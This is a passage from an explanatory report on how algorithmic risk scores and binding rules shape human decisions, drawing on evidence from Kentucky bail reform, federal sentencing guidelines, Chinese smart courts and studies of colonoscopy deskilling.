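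This increase is much larger than the four-point rise in Kentucky's release rate that Stevenson and Doleac reported in their brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), but the two figures measure different things. Before the law, about 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants already got out of jail, many presumably by paying, so waiving the payment would not always have changed whether someone was released.

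The new law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously been free to ignore. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each boundary between risk levels. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail to defendants just below each boundary.

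| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Does the recommendation differ across the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | Only after the law |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | Never |

Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but judges hear "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second. Defendants just above the boundary are also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in judges' decisions before the law from the gap after it and attributed the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation.

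Albright then used the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had considered the risk levels when doing so was optional. The recommendation is the same on both sides of this boundary, so only the label should affect decisions there. The gap in decisions before the law was about 80% as large as the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions near the boundary between moderate and high risk by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Just above that boundary, judges released 16% of defendants without money bail, so this was an increase of 30–40%.

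### Was it blame?

The estimate depends heavily on the 80% figure. If judges had used the risk levels in only half of cases before the law, the same calculation would give a lower bound of about zero. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a *Kentucky Law Journal* article, reports that many judges chose not to use the tool while it was optional. The judges' response to the labels suggests that most used it, but Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

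Her other check does not depend on the 80% figure. She looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no points on the risk score. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk without being told a label, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Other parts of the roughly 150-page law might have contributed, although Albright had already excluded the offences for which it directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

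There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence that it did so by reducing blame, because Albright's model assumes that reputation is the only thing judges stand to lose. A judge who thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy might have followed the recommendation even if nobody could criticise her. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving a reason.

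Anchoring also remains possible. A judge might feel that a moderate-risk defendant is safer once the state recommends releasing him, even though she has learned nothing new about him. The court records don't include the judges' own risk estimates, so we can't use them to rule this out. Albright, who works at the Minneapolis Fed, describes the result more cautiously on its website, as consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

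### Deciding before the score arrives

One way to rule out anchoring is to study decisions people make before they see the score. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) does this with credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Each committee consists of the loan officer who visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. It can approve or reject an application, refer it to a regional manager, or send the officer back for more information.

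Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures as the committee began to discuss it. In the first, the committee decided without a score. In the second, it saw a score based on the applicant's predicted risk of default before deciding. In the third, it made an interim decision without the score, knowing that all its members would see the score immediately afterwards, and could then revise its decision.

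Without a score, committees approved or rejected 89% of applications and passed on the other 11%. In the third group, expecting a score raised the share they decided by 3.9 percentage points before anyone had seen it. After they saw it, the increase was 5.2 points. About 75% of the effect therefore came before the score could have given them any information, although the two estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ.

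Paravisini and Schoar attribute the early effect to relations within the committee. The loan officer knows more about the applicant than the other members and may not make the effort to explain that information clearly. If a score is about to appear, colleagues will soon be able to compare it with what the officer told them. Fear of the regional manager is an unlikely explanation, because the interim decision stayed inside the committee.

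Alternatively, committees may have decided more readily because they could easily reverse an interim decision. Paravisini and Schoar point out that committees hardly ever did so. They never reversed an interim rejection, and they only once referred an application to the manager after first deciding it themselves. This suggests they took the interim decisions seriously, but a committee might still find it easier to decide when it knows it can change its mind.

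The experiment shows that people may behave differently when they expect others to see a score. It does not show that they conform to the score, since the committees had not seen it. Expecting scrutiny led the committees to make decisions they might otherwise have passed to a manager. Average loan size and default rates did not change significantly across the experiment.

### Paying more attention to risk

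A score can also change decisions by drawing attention to risk, even when nobody is worried about blame. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a predicted risk between 0% and 100%, with no recommendation, and others saw only a description of the person.

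Green and Chen needed to know whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or how much importance they gave to risk. Asking the same participants for both an estimate and a decision would have made everyone think about risk, with or without a score. They therefore asked a quarter of participants to estimate risks and the rest to make decisions. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a proxy for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

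Suppose that, among defendants they consider 30% likely to misbehave, people without the score detain 40% and people with the score detain 50%. The extra detentions can't come from higher estimates of risk, so the score must have changed how much risk people would accept.

Green and Chen found shifts of this kind in both settings. In the bail decisions, participants who saw the score responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan decisions, those who saw the score became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The scores made people's predictions more accurate, but the change in how people weighed risk counteracted this benefit.

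These participants had no careers or reputations to protect, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain their decisions. The same problem may occur in a court whose judges become stricter after seeing scores, and researchers could easily mistake it for defensive conformity. But that problem doesn't explain the Kentucky results well, because low- and moderate-risk defendants there received more lenient decisions and the treatment of high-risk defendants changed little.

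In the experiment, the people who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, but those who made decisions could not. If the estimators paid more attention to the score, their estimates would not match the risks that the decision-makers had in mind. That mismatch could explain part of the apparent change in how people weighed risk.

### Telling fear of blame from anchoring

Anchoring and defensive conformity can both raise adherence, but they should leave different signs.

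| What to examine | Anchoring | Defensive conformity | Do ordinary records contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of overrides | No general preference for the safer choice | Mostly towards the choice that is safer for the decider | Yes, if they include the recommendation |
| Cases with the same score but different recommendations | Similar decisions, unless people anchor on the recommendation too | Decisions follow the recommendation | Only if the rule changes or has a cutoff |
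| Who can see an override | Little effect | Fewer overrides that could attract blame | Sometimes |
| Private judgement and recorded decision | They match | They differ in some cases | No |

The direction of overrides is the easiest sign to check, but also the easiest to misread. Green and Chen note that judges in many American courts override recommendations to release more often than recommendations to detain. Judges who fear blame would do this, since detention rarely produces a visible mistake, but so would judges who are stricter than the tool's designers. In Kentucky, the only recommendation set by law was leniency, so every override was harsh, whatever the judge's motive.

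Decision-makers can also override a tool mostly in the direction that exposes them to more blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) covers 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Releases against the tool's recommendation, which exposed judges to more blame, therefore made up about 58% of overrides (0.20 × 0.67 = 13.4% of all cases, compared with 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% for detentions). These judges were not generally afraid to contradict the tool, though they might have done so even more often if nobody had been watching.

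Elections give a better test, because public scrutiny changes while the judge and the tool stay the same. Seventeen of the 55 judges faced re-election in 2017. Angelova and colleagues found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

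Anchoring can't easily explain the pre-election timing, since judges had no reason to find the score more convincing for just those few months. Fear of blame can explain it, but that fear may have little to do with the tool. A judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even if she had never seen a score. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers could compare defendants just above and below the score at which it recommends detention. If judges become stricter only with those above the cutoff as an election nears, they are probably worried about defying the recommendation.

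Being watched can also push people away from a tool. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that workers may look lazy if they always follow AI advice and resistant to new technology if they rarely do. In its experiment, participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI advice, and they could do worse when they were concerned about what someone they had recently met thought of their choices. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that using AI evoked stronger regret than relying on human advice, and that going against a norm increased regret. Following the tool is therefore safest where colleagues and managers expect it. In a hospital whose senior doctors distrust AI, a cautious junior doctor might protect herself by ignoring it.

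The most direct sign that deciders are following the score to protect themselves from blame is that they privately disagree with the decisions they record. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study described such disagreement, citing legal risk. Ordinary records contain only the decision. Albright could reconstruct each defendant's points from Kentucky's court files, but the files did not record what staff and judges had discussed on the phone or what the judges believed.

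An agency could collect the missing evidence from a sample of its cases. Each decider would make a provisional decision before seeing the score. After seeing it, she would give researchers a confidential estimate of the risk and then record her final decision. For a random half of the cases, she would know in advance that a supervisor would review any override. If expecting that review changed her decisions but not her confidential estimates, she would be responding to the scrutiny and not to the information in the score. Green and Chen warn that asking for an estimate can itself make people think more about risk, so the agency would need to ask for one in both halves.

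## Did a rule or a manager impose the uniformity?

A rule can make decisions more alike even when the people making them still disagree. The best-measured example comes from US federal sentencing and involves no AI. After the United States introduced binding sentencing guidelines in 1987, the typical gap between two judges shrank by about a third. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the spread between judges doubled. Some Chinese courts reportedly require judges to justify decisions that differ from software's suggestions, but there is little evidence on whether those judges have become more alike.

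### The sentencing grid

Before 1987 a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed the choice. Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines, which applied to crimes committed after 1 November 1987.

A judge who follows the guidelines first works out an offence level from 1 to 43. Trespass starts at level 4, for example, and kidnapping at 32 (Yang 2013, *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*). The judge then adjusts the level for details such as the use of a firearm, and places the defendant in one of six categories based on past convictions. The level and category correspond to one of 258 boxes in a grid (43 × 6), and each box contains a range of months in prison. The top of a range can exceed the bottom by up to 25% or six months, whichever is greater,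 so a box might run from 100 to 125 months.

Judges could leave the range in two situations. They could go below it if the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else and the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence. They could also go above or below it if they explained on the record why the case was atypical, and an appeal court could review that explanation. Anderson and colleagues report that, by the mid-1990s, judges used the first exception in nearly 20% of cases and the second in another 10–12%. About 70% of sentences therefore stayed within the range.

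### How far the judges converged

Anderson and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to judges to measure how much their sentences differed. They analysed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, and left out offices where the mix of offences differed too much between judges for the assignment to look random. The expected gap in sentence length between two typical judges in the same office fell from about 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to about 11% in 1988–93. Sentences were getting longer, so the gap in months fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9.

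Turnover among judges and changes in the mix of crimes do not explain the fall. When the researchers followed the same judges over time, the gap fell from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%, depending on the years they compared. It also fell when they held the mix of crimes constant. Their most cautious comparison leaves out 1988, when judges were still adjusting to the guidelines, and shows a fall from about 17% to 13%, which could be due to chance.

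The timing also leaves some doubt about which rule was responsible. The gap had finished falling among cases filed in 1988–89, yet judges applied the guidelines to only about half of those cases. Many of the crimes predated the guidelines, and some courts were waiting for a ruling on whether the guidelines were constitutional. If the guidelines had caused the whole fall, the gap should have kept shrinking as judges applied them to more cases. Instead it levelled off, though the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small further fall. Anderson and colleagues suspect that a 1986 federal law contributed substantially by setting minimum prison terms for many drug crimes, which also limited judges' choices.

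Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, also relied on random assignment and reached a similar conclusion. Two of the three worked for the Sentencing Commission. According to Yang, they found that the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. If the total variation had stayed the same, the standard deviation between judges would have fallen by about 27%. Hofer and colleagues call this "modest but meaningful success", but some types of case showed no improvement, or improved only in certain cities, and regional differences in drug-trafficking sentences seem to have grown.

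Both studies compare judges' average sentences, so they cannot show how often two judges would have agreed on the same defendant. Anderson and colleagues also did not measure the effect of parole, differences between prosecutors, or whether punishments were proportionate to the crimes. Before 1987, parole officials used a grid similar to the guidelines' to decide when prisoners were released, so two people given very different sentences for the same crime might have served similar terms. The guidelines may therefore have reduced differences in sentences more than differences in time served.

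### When the rule was lifted

In January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory guidelines were unconstitutional. According to *Implementing 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)(6) After Booker* (2006), the problem was that judges had to increase sentences because of facts that no jury had found beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more freedom by letting them reject the Commission's policies and telling appeal courts to defer to their decisions.

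This history makes *Booker* a useful test, because the Court did not lift the rule because judges' views had changed. If the judges had come to agree, they could have kept giving similar sentences after the rule was lifted. Yang matched more than 600,000 defendants from 2000–2009 to their judges. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months. The standard deviation doubled, so the variance between judges roughly quadrupled. The version published in the *New York University Law Review* (Yang 2014) covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports a doubling.

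The spread may still have been smaller, relative to the length of sentences, than before the guidelines. If judges' effects follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two judges is about 1.13 standard deviations, so the gap rose from 2.9 months to 6.0. A later paper, *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015), treats two months as 4% of the average sentence, which implies an average of about 50 months. The gap therefore rose from about 6% of the average sentence to 12%, compared with 17% in 1986–87, before the guidelines. This comparison is rough because the studies used different courts and methods.

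The rebound suggests that many judges had never accepted the ranges they were applying. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. But the spread could also have grown because new judges joined the bench. Those who joined after *Booker* sentenced outside the guideline range more often than colleagues who had worked under the mandatory system. Suppose that, in similar cases, five judges give sentences 2 months above the average and five give sentences 2 months below it, so the standard deviation is 2 months. If one from each group retires and their replacements are 8 months above and 8 months below the average, the standard deviation doubles to 4 months, even though the other eight judges sentence as before. Yang's data end about four years after *Booker*, so newcomers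 were probably a minority, but a better test would follow only the judges who served under both systems.

The absence of a rebound would be harder to interpret. After almost two decades of starting every sentence from the grid, some judges may have kept using it out of habit or become anchored to its numbers. Their sentences would then have stayed close together even if the judges would have chosen very different ones without the grid.

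Judges can also converge after a rule is lifted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) examined differences between judges in 30 cities. Law360 reports that these differences grew in most of the cities, but in Oklahoma City they shrank. Sentences there fell from just over 7% below the guidelines in 2007–11 to more than 19% below in 2011–17, so the judges became more alike as they moved away from the Commission's advice.

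Courts under the same advisory guidelines still differ greatly in how much their judges' sentences vary. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared 873 judges' median prison sentences from 2016–2020 in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. Every judge had the same median in seven of the 159 courthouses, while in five the medians differed by more than 60 months. TRAC did not remove the effects of chance, and courthouses with more judges will tend to have larger gaps, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

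### Choices that move to someone else

The gap between judges can also shrink because another official now makes the choice that determines the sentence. Suppose a rule requires 120 months for one charge and 60 for a lesser charge, and every judge obeys it. One prosecutor brings the heavier charge against 80% of comparable defendants, and a colleague does so against 40%. The first prosecutor's defendants average 108 months and the second's average 84. If every judge gets the same mix of cases from the two prosecutors, the variance between judges is zero, but a defendant's sentence still depends heavily on which prosecutor handled the case.

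Anderson and colleagues warn that the guidelines probably increased the influence of prosecutors, probation officers and police. For example, an undercover agent can affect the sentence by choosing how much of a drug to buy, because the offence level depends on the quantity. Judges could reduce a defendant's sentence for helping with other prosecutions only when prosecutors asked, and prosecutors' policies varied widely. In 1994, judges gave these reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania.

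Yang found signs of the same problem after *Booker*. When she left out cases in which prosecutors had used a charge with a minimum sentence, the differences between judges fell by almost half. Prosecutors seem to apply these charges selectively depending on the judge, perhaps by filing new charges after the court has assigned the case. If so, some of the apparent difference between judges comes from prosecutors' reactions to them. A lottery makes judges' caseloads comparable when cases are assigned, but later changes to the charges can make them differ. Yang's result concerns the size of the differences and does not show that prosecutors caused them to double.

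An AI tool can also shift choices to staff at an earlier stage. If deciders must follow the score, the staff who enter the facts or choose which cases to score gain influence over the result. Researchers who measure only the spread between deciders will miss that change. They also need to compare the earlier staff with one another, ideally by assigning cases to them at random.

### Consultation rules in Chinese courts

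Uniformity is an explicit aim of China's "smart court" programme. In *Smart courts, smart justice?*, Papagianneas (2024) reports that the country's chief justice called on courts to use information technology to unify the standards for judgments and give similar sentences in similar cases. Shanghai's "206" system recommends similar past cases to both judges and prosecutors, at stages from pre-trial detention to sentencing, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub.

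Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* uses fieldwork and court documents to explain how such systems can become mandates. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and court authorities often decide which cases count as similar. If a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines, the software flags it, and the judge must justify the difference to the court's leadership before going ahead. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a system that drafts whole judgments.

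It is less clear how widely these duties apply. Press reports in 2022 said that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation. *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, a *South China Morning Post* article by Chen, cites the Supreme People's Court as saying that AI has a role in every verdict. But the official report behind the article, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), presents the recommendation of similar cases as assistance and states neither duty. The head of a Shenzhen court likewise told the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) that AI supports judges and does not take away their responsibility. Papagianneas finds that smart courts vary considerably between regions, so judges' duties may differ from city to city.

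In the official report, Xu and colleagues write that the programme can reduce judges' clerical work by more than 30%, has made trials over 20% more efficient, and saved society 302.4 billion yuan between 2019 and 2021. They do not compare similar courts with and without the software. Their performance indicators include how many judgments courts publish and how accurately software transcribes speech, but not how often judges agree. Luo gives evidence of pressure to conform but does not measure the variance between judges either.

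Researchers could try to measure the effect of deviation alerts by comparing courts that adopted them at different times. If one city's courts adopted them two years before another's, researchers could compare how the spread between judges changed in each city. Getting representative data would be difficult. China's public database held more than 137 million court decisions by late 2022, but Papagianneas reports that courts have published fewer since 2021 and have removed many criminal and administrative cases. If judges disagree most about controversial cases, removing those cases will make judges look more alike than they are.

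Screening claims before they reach a judge could have the same effect, because judges cannot disagree about claims they never see. Luo reports that filing systems that search for keywords may reject complex or unusual claims.

### Recognising a mandate in case records

When a rule sets limits, decisions often cluster at those limits. Suppose five judges would sentence the same defendant to 60, 90, 110, 130 and 160 months, and a new rule allows only 100 to 125. If they obey reluctantly, moving only as far as the rule requires, they will choose 100, 100, 110, 125 and 125. The standard deviation falls from 34 months to 11, but four of the five sentences are at a limit. If an AI's score had changed the judges' views instead, their sentences could cluster anywhere, including well inside the limits.

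The date of a change also helps show whether a rule caused it. Judges' opinions and skills usually change gradually, whereas a rule can change decisions in a day. But a new score can also have an immediate effect, so researchers learn most when the tool and the rule arrive at different times, as they did in Kentucky's bail system. Ideally, researchers would sort cases by whether the rule legally applied. Anderson and colleagues knew when each case was filed but not when the crime took place, so they could not separate the effects of the guidelines and the 1986 law more clearly.

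| Sign of a mandate | How it might appear with an AI tool | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change on the date of the rule | Overrides fall when managers start to require written reasons, months after the tool arrived | Another policy that began at the same time |
| Decisions crowded at the limits | Many loans are exactly the largest that an officer can approve without a manager | Round numbers or local custom |
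| More discretion at an earlier stage | Differences grow between the staff who enter facts or select cases | Changes in which staff receive which cases |
| A rebound after repeal | The spread returns when managers stop requiring reasons | New staff or a different mix of cases |

People often mistakenly measure consistency by how closely decisions match the rule. The Sentencing Commission did something similar in 1991, when it grouped cases by the factors in its own guidelines and found less disparity after the guidelines took effect. Anderson and colleagues object that this only confirmed that judges were following the guidelines more closely. A court would make the same mistake if it measured agreement between judges by the share of judgments that its software did not flag.

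Managers can also impose uniformity without a written rule, for example by mentioning overrides in performance reviews. Such pressure may have no official start date or limit to look for, and it may be hard to distinguish from an informal fear of blame. Internal messages, training materials and appraisal forms would be better evidence of it than the decisions themselves.

### Uniform decisions and accurate ones

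A mandate improves accuracy only if the rule is more accurate than the judgements it replaces. In the hypothetical court whose judges estimated defendants' risks, the mean squared error was 16 without a tool. If the chief judge makes everyone adopt the score, the variance between judges falls to zero and the only remaining error is the score's own. The mean squared error then falls to 4 with the accurate score but rises to 64 with the inaccurate one. A score with an error variance of 16 would leave accuracy unchanged.

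Full compliance with the accurate score is still slightly worse than giving it the best weight, because it discards information that the judges have and the score does not include. The best weight brought the mean squared error down to 3.2. A mandate may still be worthwhile if the judges would otherwise give the score far too little weight.

Criminal sentences are harder to assess because people disagree about what a correct one would be. Hofer and colleagues mention offenders who care for young children. Many people would want a judge to take the children into account, but an offender without children might think it unfair to receive a longer sentence for the same crime. If a rule makes every judge ignore the children, the judges become more consistent, but whether their sentences have improved depends on the purpose of punishment. Anderson and colleagues warn that even when the choice of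 judge does not affect the sentence, a system may be unjustifiably uniform, treating offenders alike despite relevant differences.

A rule can also make sentences more alike by making the lenient ones harsher. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the average sentence rose from 29 months in 1986–87 to 35 in 1988–93, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero. Anderson and colleagues note that critics could attribute much of the convergence to the loss of lenient sentences. The gap between judges could have fallen just as much with shorter sentences if the Commission had set lower ranges.

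Removing a mandate can also affect fairness, and the spread between judges would not reveal a bias they all shared. In *Free at Last?*, Yang found that after *Booker*, Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants. Of the other researchers she cites in her 2013 paper, some found no significant change in racial differences in sentence length, and others attributed the recent increases mainly to minimum sentences.

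## Have deciders lost the skill to decide without the tool?

There is some evidence that people decide less well without an AI tool once they are used to having it, but it comes mainly from one study of Polish doctors. A longer trial in Norway found no lasting change. An organisation can't tell from its everyday results whether its staff have lost the skill, because those results depend on the tool as well as the staff.

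### Why the loss stays hidden

Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 80% of tumours unaided and 92% with an AI tool. Five years later they still find 92% with the tool and agree with one another as closely as ever, but without it they would find only 65%. The hospital's records won't show this decline until the tool breaks down or patients arrive with a kind of tumour it can't recognise.

To detect the loss earlier, the hospital has to test the radiologists without the tool and compare their scores with their earlier unaided scores. It also has to compare any decline with that of colleagues who never had the tool, because something else, such as harder scans, may be responsible. If those colleagues fell from 80% to 75% over the same five years, the tool probably accounts for only 10 of the 15 points that its users lost.

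The comparison with colleagues matters most for new staff. Someone who has used the tool since the first day of training has no earlier record of deciding without it, and may never have learned to do so.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

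The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas (precancerous growths) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients. The margin of error around this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Differences in the patients' age and sex don't explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should have made adenomas rarer, but more of them were men, which should have made adenomas more common. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% before adjusting for such differences and by 31% after. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded in 37% of cases, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

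The doctors also became busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, even without the 100 the researchers left out at each centre. Doctors in a hurry might miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. The study did not randomly assign doctors to start using the AI or carry on without it, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal changes or longer trends could also have contributed. Data from similar centres that never adopted the AI would have helped, because if detection had fallen there too, the AI could not have been the whole cause.

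Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they expected the AI to point things out. Budzyń and colleagues say the result suggests an effect on doctors' behaviour. Doctors might start searching carefully again as soon as they noticed the lapse, but they would need retraining to recover a lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a precise comparison.

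### A longer trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to a replication. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

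| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps while they had the AI. In the last phase, without it, they found fewer than with the AI but still more than before it. Their patients in that phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were probably more polyps to find. Adjusted for these differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI.

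The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage. The margin of error for the change between the first and last phases runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. That narrowly excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, but the two studies counted different growths. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

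The two studies may not contradict each other. In Poland, the doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it. In Norway, the doctors spent the whole last phase without AI, and the experienced ones did an average of 174 colonoscopies each in that time. If they missed more polyps at first and then recovered, the phase average could hide the dip. The trial also included no doctors who never used AI. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have offset some loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no clear improvement with time.

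Ten of the doctors in the Norwegian study did at least 40 colonoscopies in every phase. The standard deviation of their detection rates was 10.1 percentage points before the AI, 11.7 with it and 9.4 afterwards. With so few doctors, these changes could easily be due to chance. The differences between individuals lasted much longer than any effect of the AI. One experienced doctor found polyps in 12%, 13% and 9% of patients in the three phases, and another in 37%, 35% and 38%. Some of that gap may come from differences between their patients, because the doctors worked at three different clinics.

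There is little other evidence on colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study "a reassuring signal".

### When the tool teaches

People can also learn from a tool. In their lung-cancer experiments, He and colleagues first taught the trainees with ten example scans. Some trainees also saw the AI's outline of the suspicious spot, its estimate of the chance of cancer and several measurements, while others studied the same scans without the AI's help. Both groups then diagnosed 30 new scans unaided. Those who had learned with AI were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the others. The difference is about one more correct diagnosis in 30 scans, with a margin of error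 running from almost nothing to six percentage points.

In a second experiment with different trainees, the AI's examples showed only where the spot was and how likely it was to be cancer. Trainees who had learned from these examples scored 82.4% when they later worked without AI, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had it. Trainees who lost the AI halfway through the 30 scans did best, scoring 87.7% on the second half.

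He and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned because they could see the scan next to the AI's answer and had a prize to work for. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a chatbot gave school students complete solutions to mathematics problems, and the students then did worse when they lost access to it. Users may get no practice when a tool does the whole task.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) also report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so those who trained with AI may already have been more able.

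These results concern beginners, who have little skill to lose. The same tool might teach trainees what to look for but make specialists look less carefully. An organisation that tested only its trainees could therefore miss a decline in its senior staff's skill.

### Mornings with the score and afternoons without it

Researchers can compare decisions with and without a tool when it is available for only part of the day. In December 2021, a large county in the western United States began scoring reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Because of a technical limit in the county's computer system, the teams that screened reports could see the score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones.

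Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this limit to study the score's effect. Each team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports. Teams were not fixed, because staff signed up for meetings that suited their schedules. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some other cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects faded over time, even though teams seem to have consulted the score more often.

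The evidence for these effects is weak. The data cover about 130,000 records of children named in reports between 2020 and 2023, but the main estimates use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the score was introduced. But in the limitations section, Haim and Vaithianathan say unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible, so they couldn't check how the two sessions had differed beforehand. After the score was introduced, morning teams sent 48% of cases for investigation and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The main estimates, which use a different set of cases, link the score to fewer investigations. The effect may not be real, since its direction depends on which cases are used.

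Even a perfect comparison of mornings and afternoons would measure reliance on the score, not lasting loss of skill. Suppose teams made the right decision on 80% of reports before the score was introduced. Two years later, they are right 84% of the time in the morning, with the score, and 76% in the afternoon, without it. The eight-point gap shows how much they now depend on the score, but we need the earlier 80% to tell that their unaided decisions have become worse. If they had been right 76% of the time before the score was introduced, the gap would be the same, but they would have lost no skill.

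A long-term loss of skill would affect the same staff in both sessions, so subtracting one session's results from the other's would hide it. A large loss is unlikely in this county, though, because staff screened reports only several times a month and saw the score in only some of those meetings.

### Following people over repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi propose comparing people on the same date who have different histories of use. A hospital could, for example, compare its radiologists this way after a year.

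| History with the tool | Tumours found in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Had it for the first time in month 12 | 90% |
| Had it all year | 87% |
| Had it for 11 months, then lost it | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain from using the tool for the first time, 90 − 80 = 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from repeated use, 87 − 90 = −3 points, perhaps because the radiologists have begun to trust the tool too much or to ignore its warnings. Together they give the tool's overall benefit after a year, 7 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, 74 − 80 = −6 points. A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive one would mean that users had learned something from the tool. A hospital that measured only the overall benefit would not detect the six-point loss.

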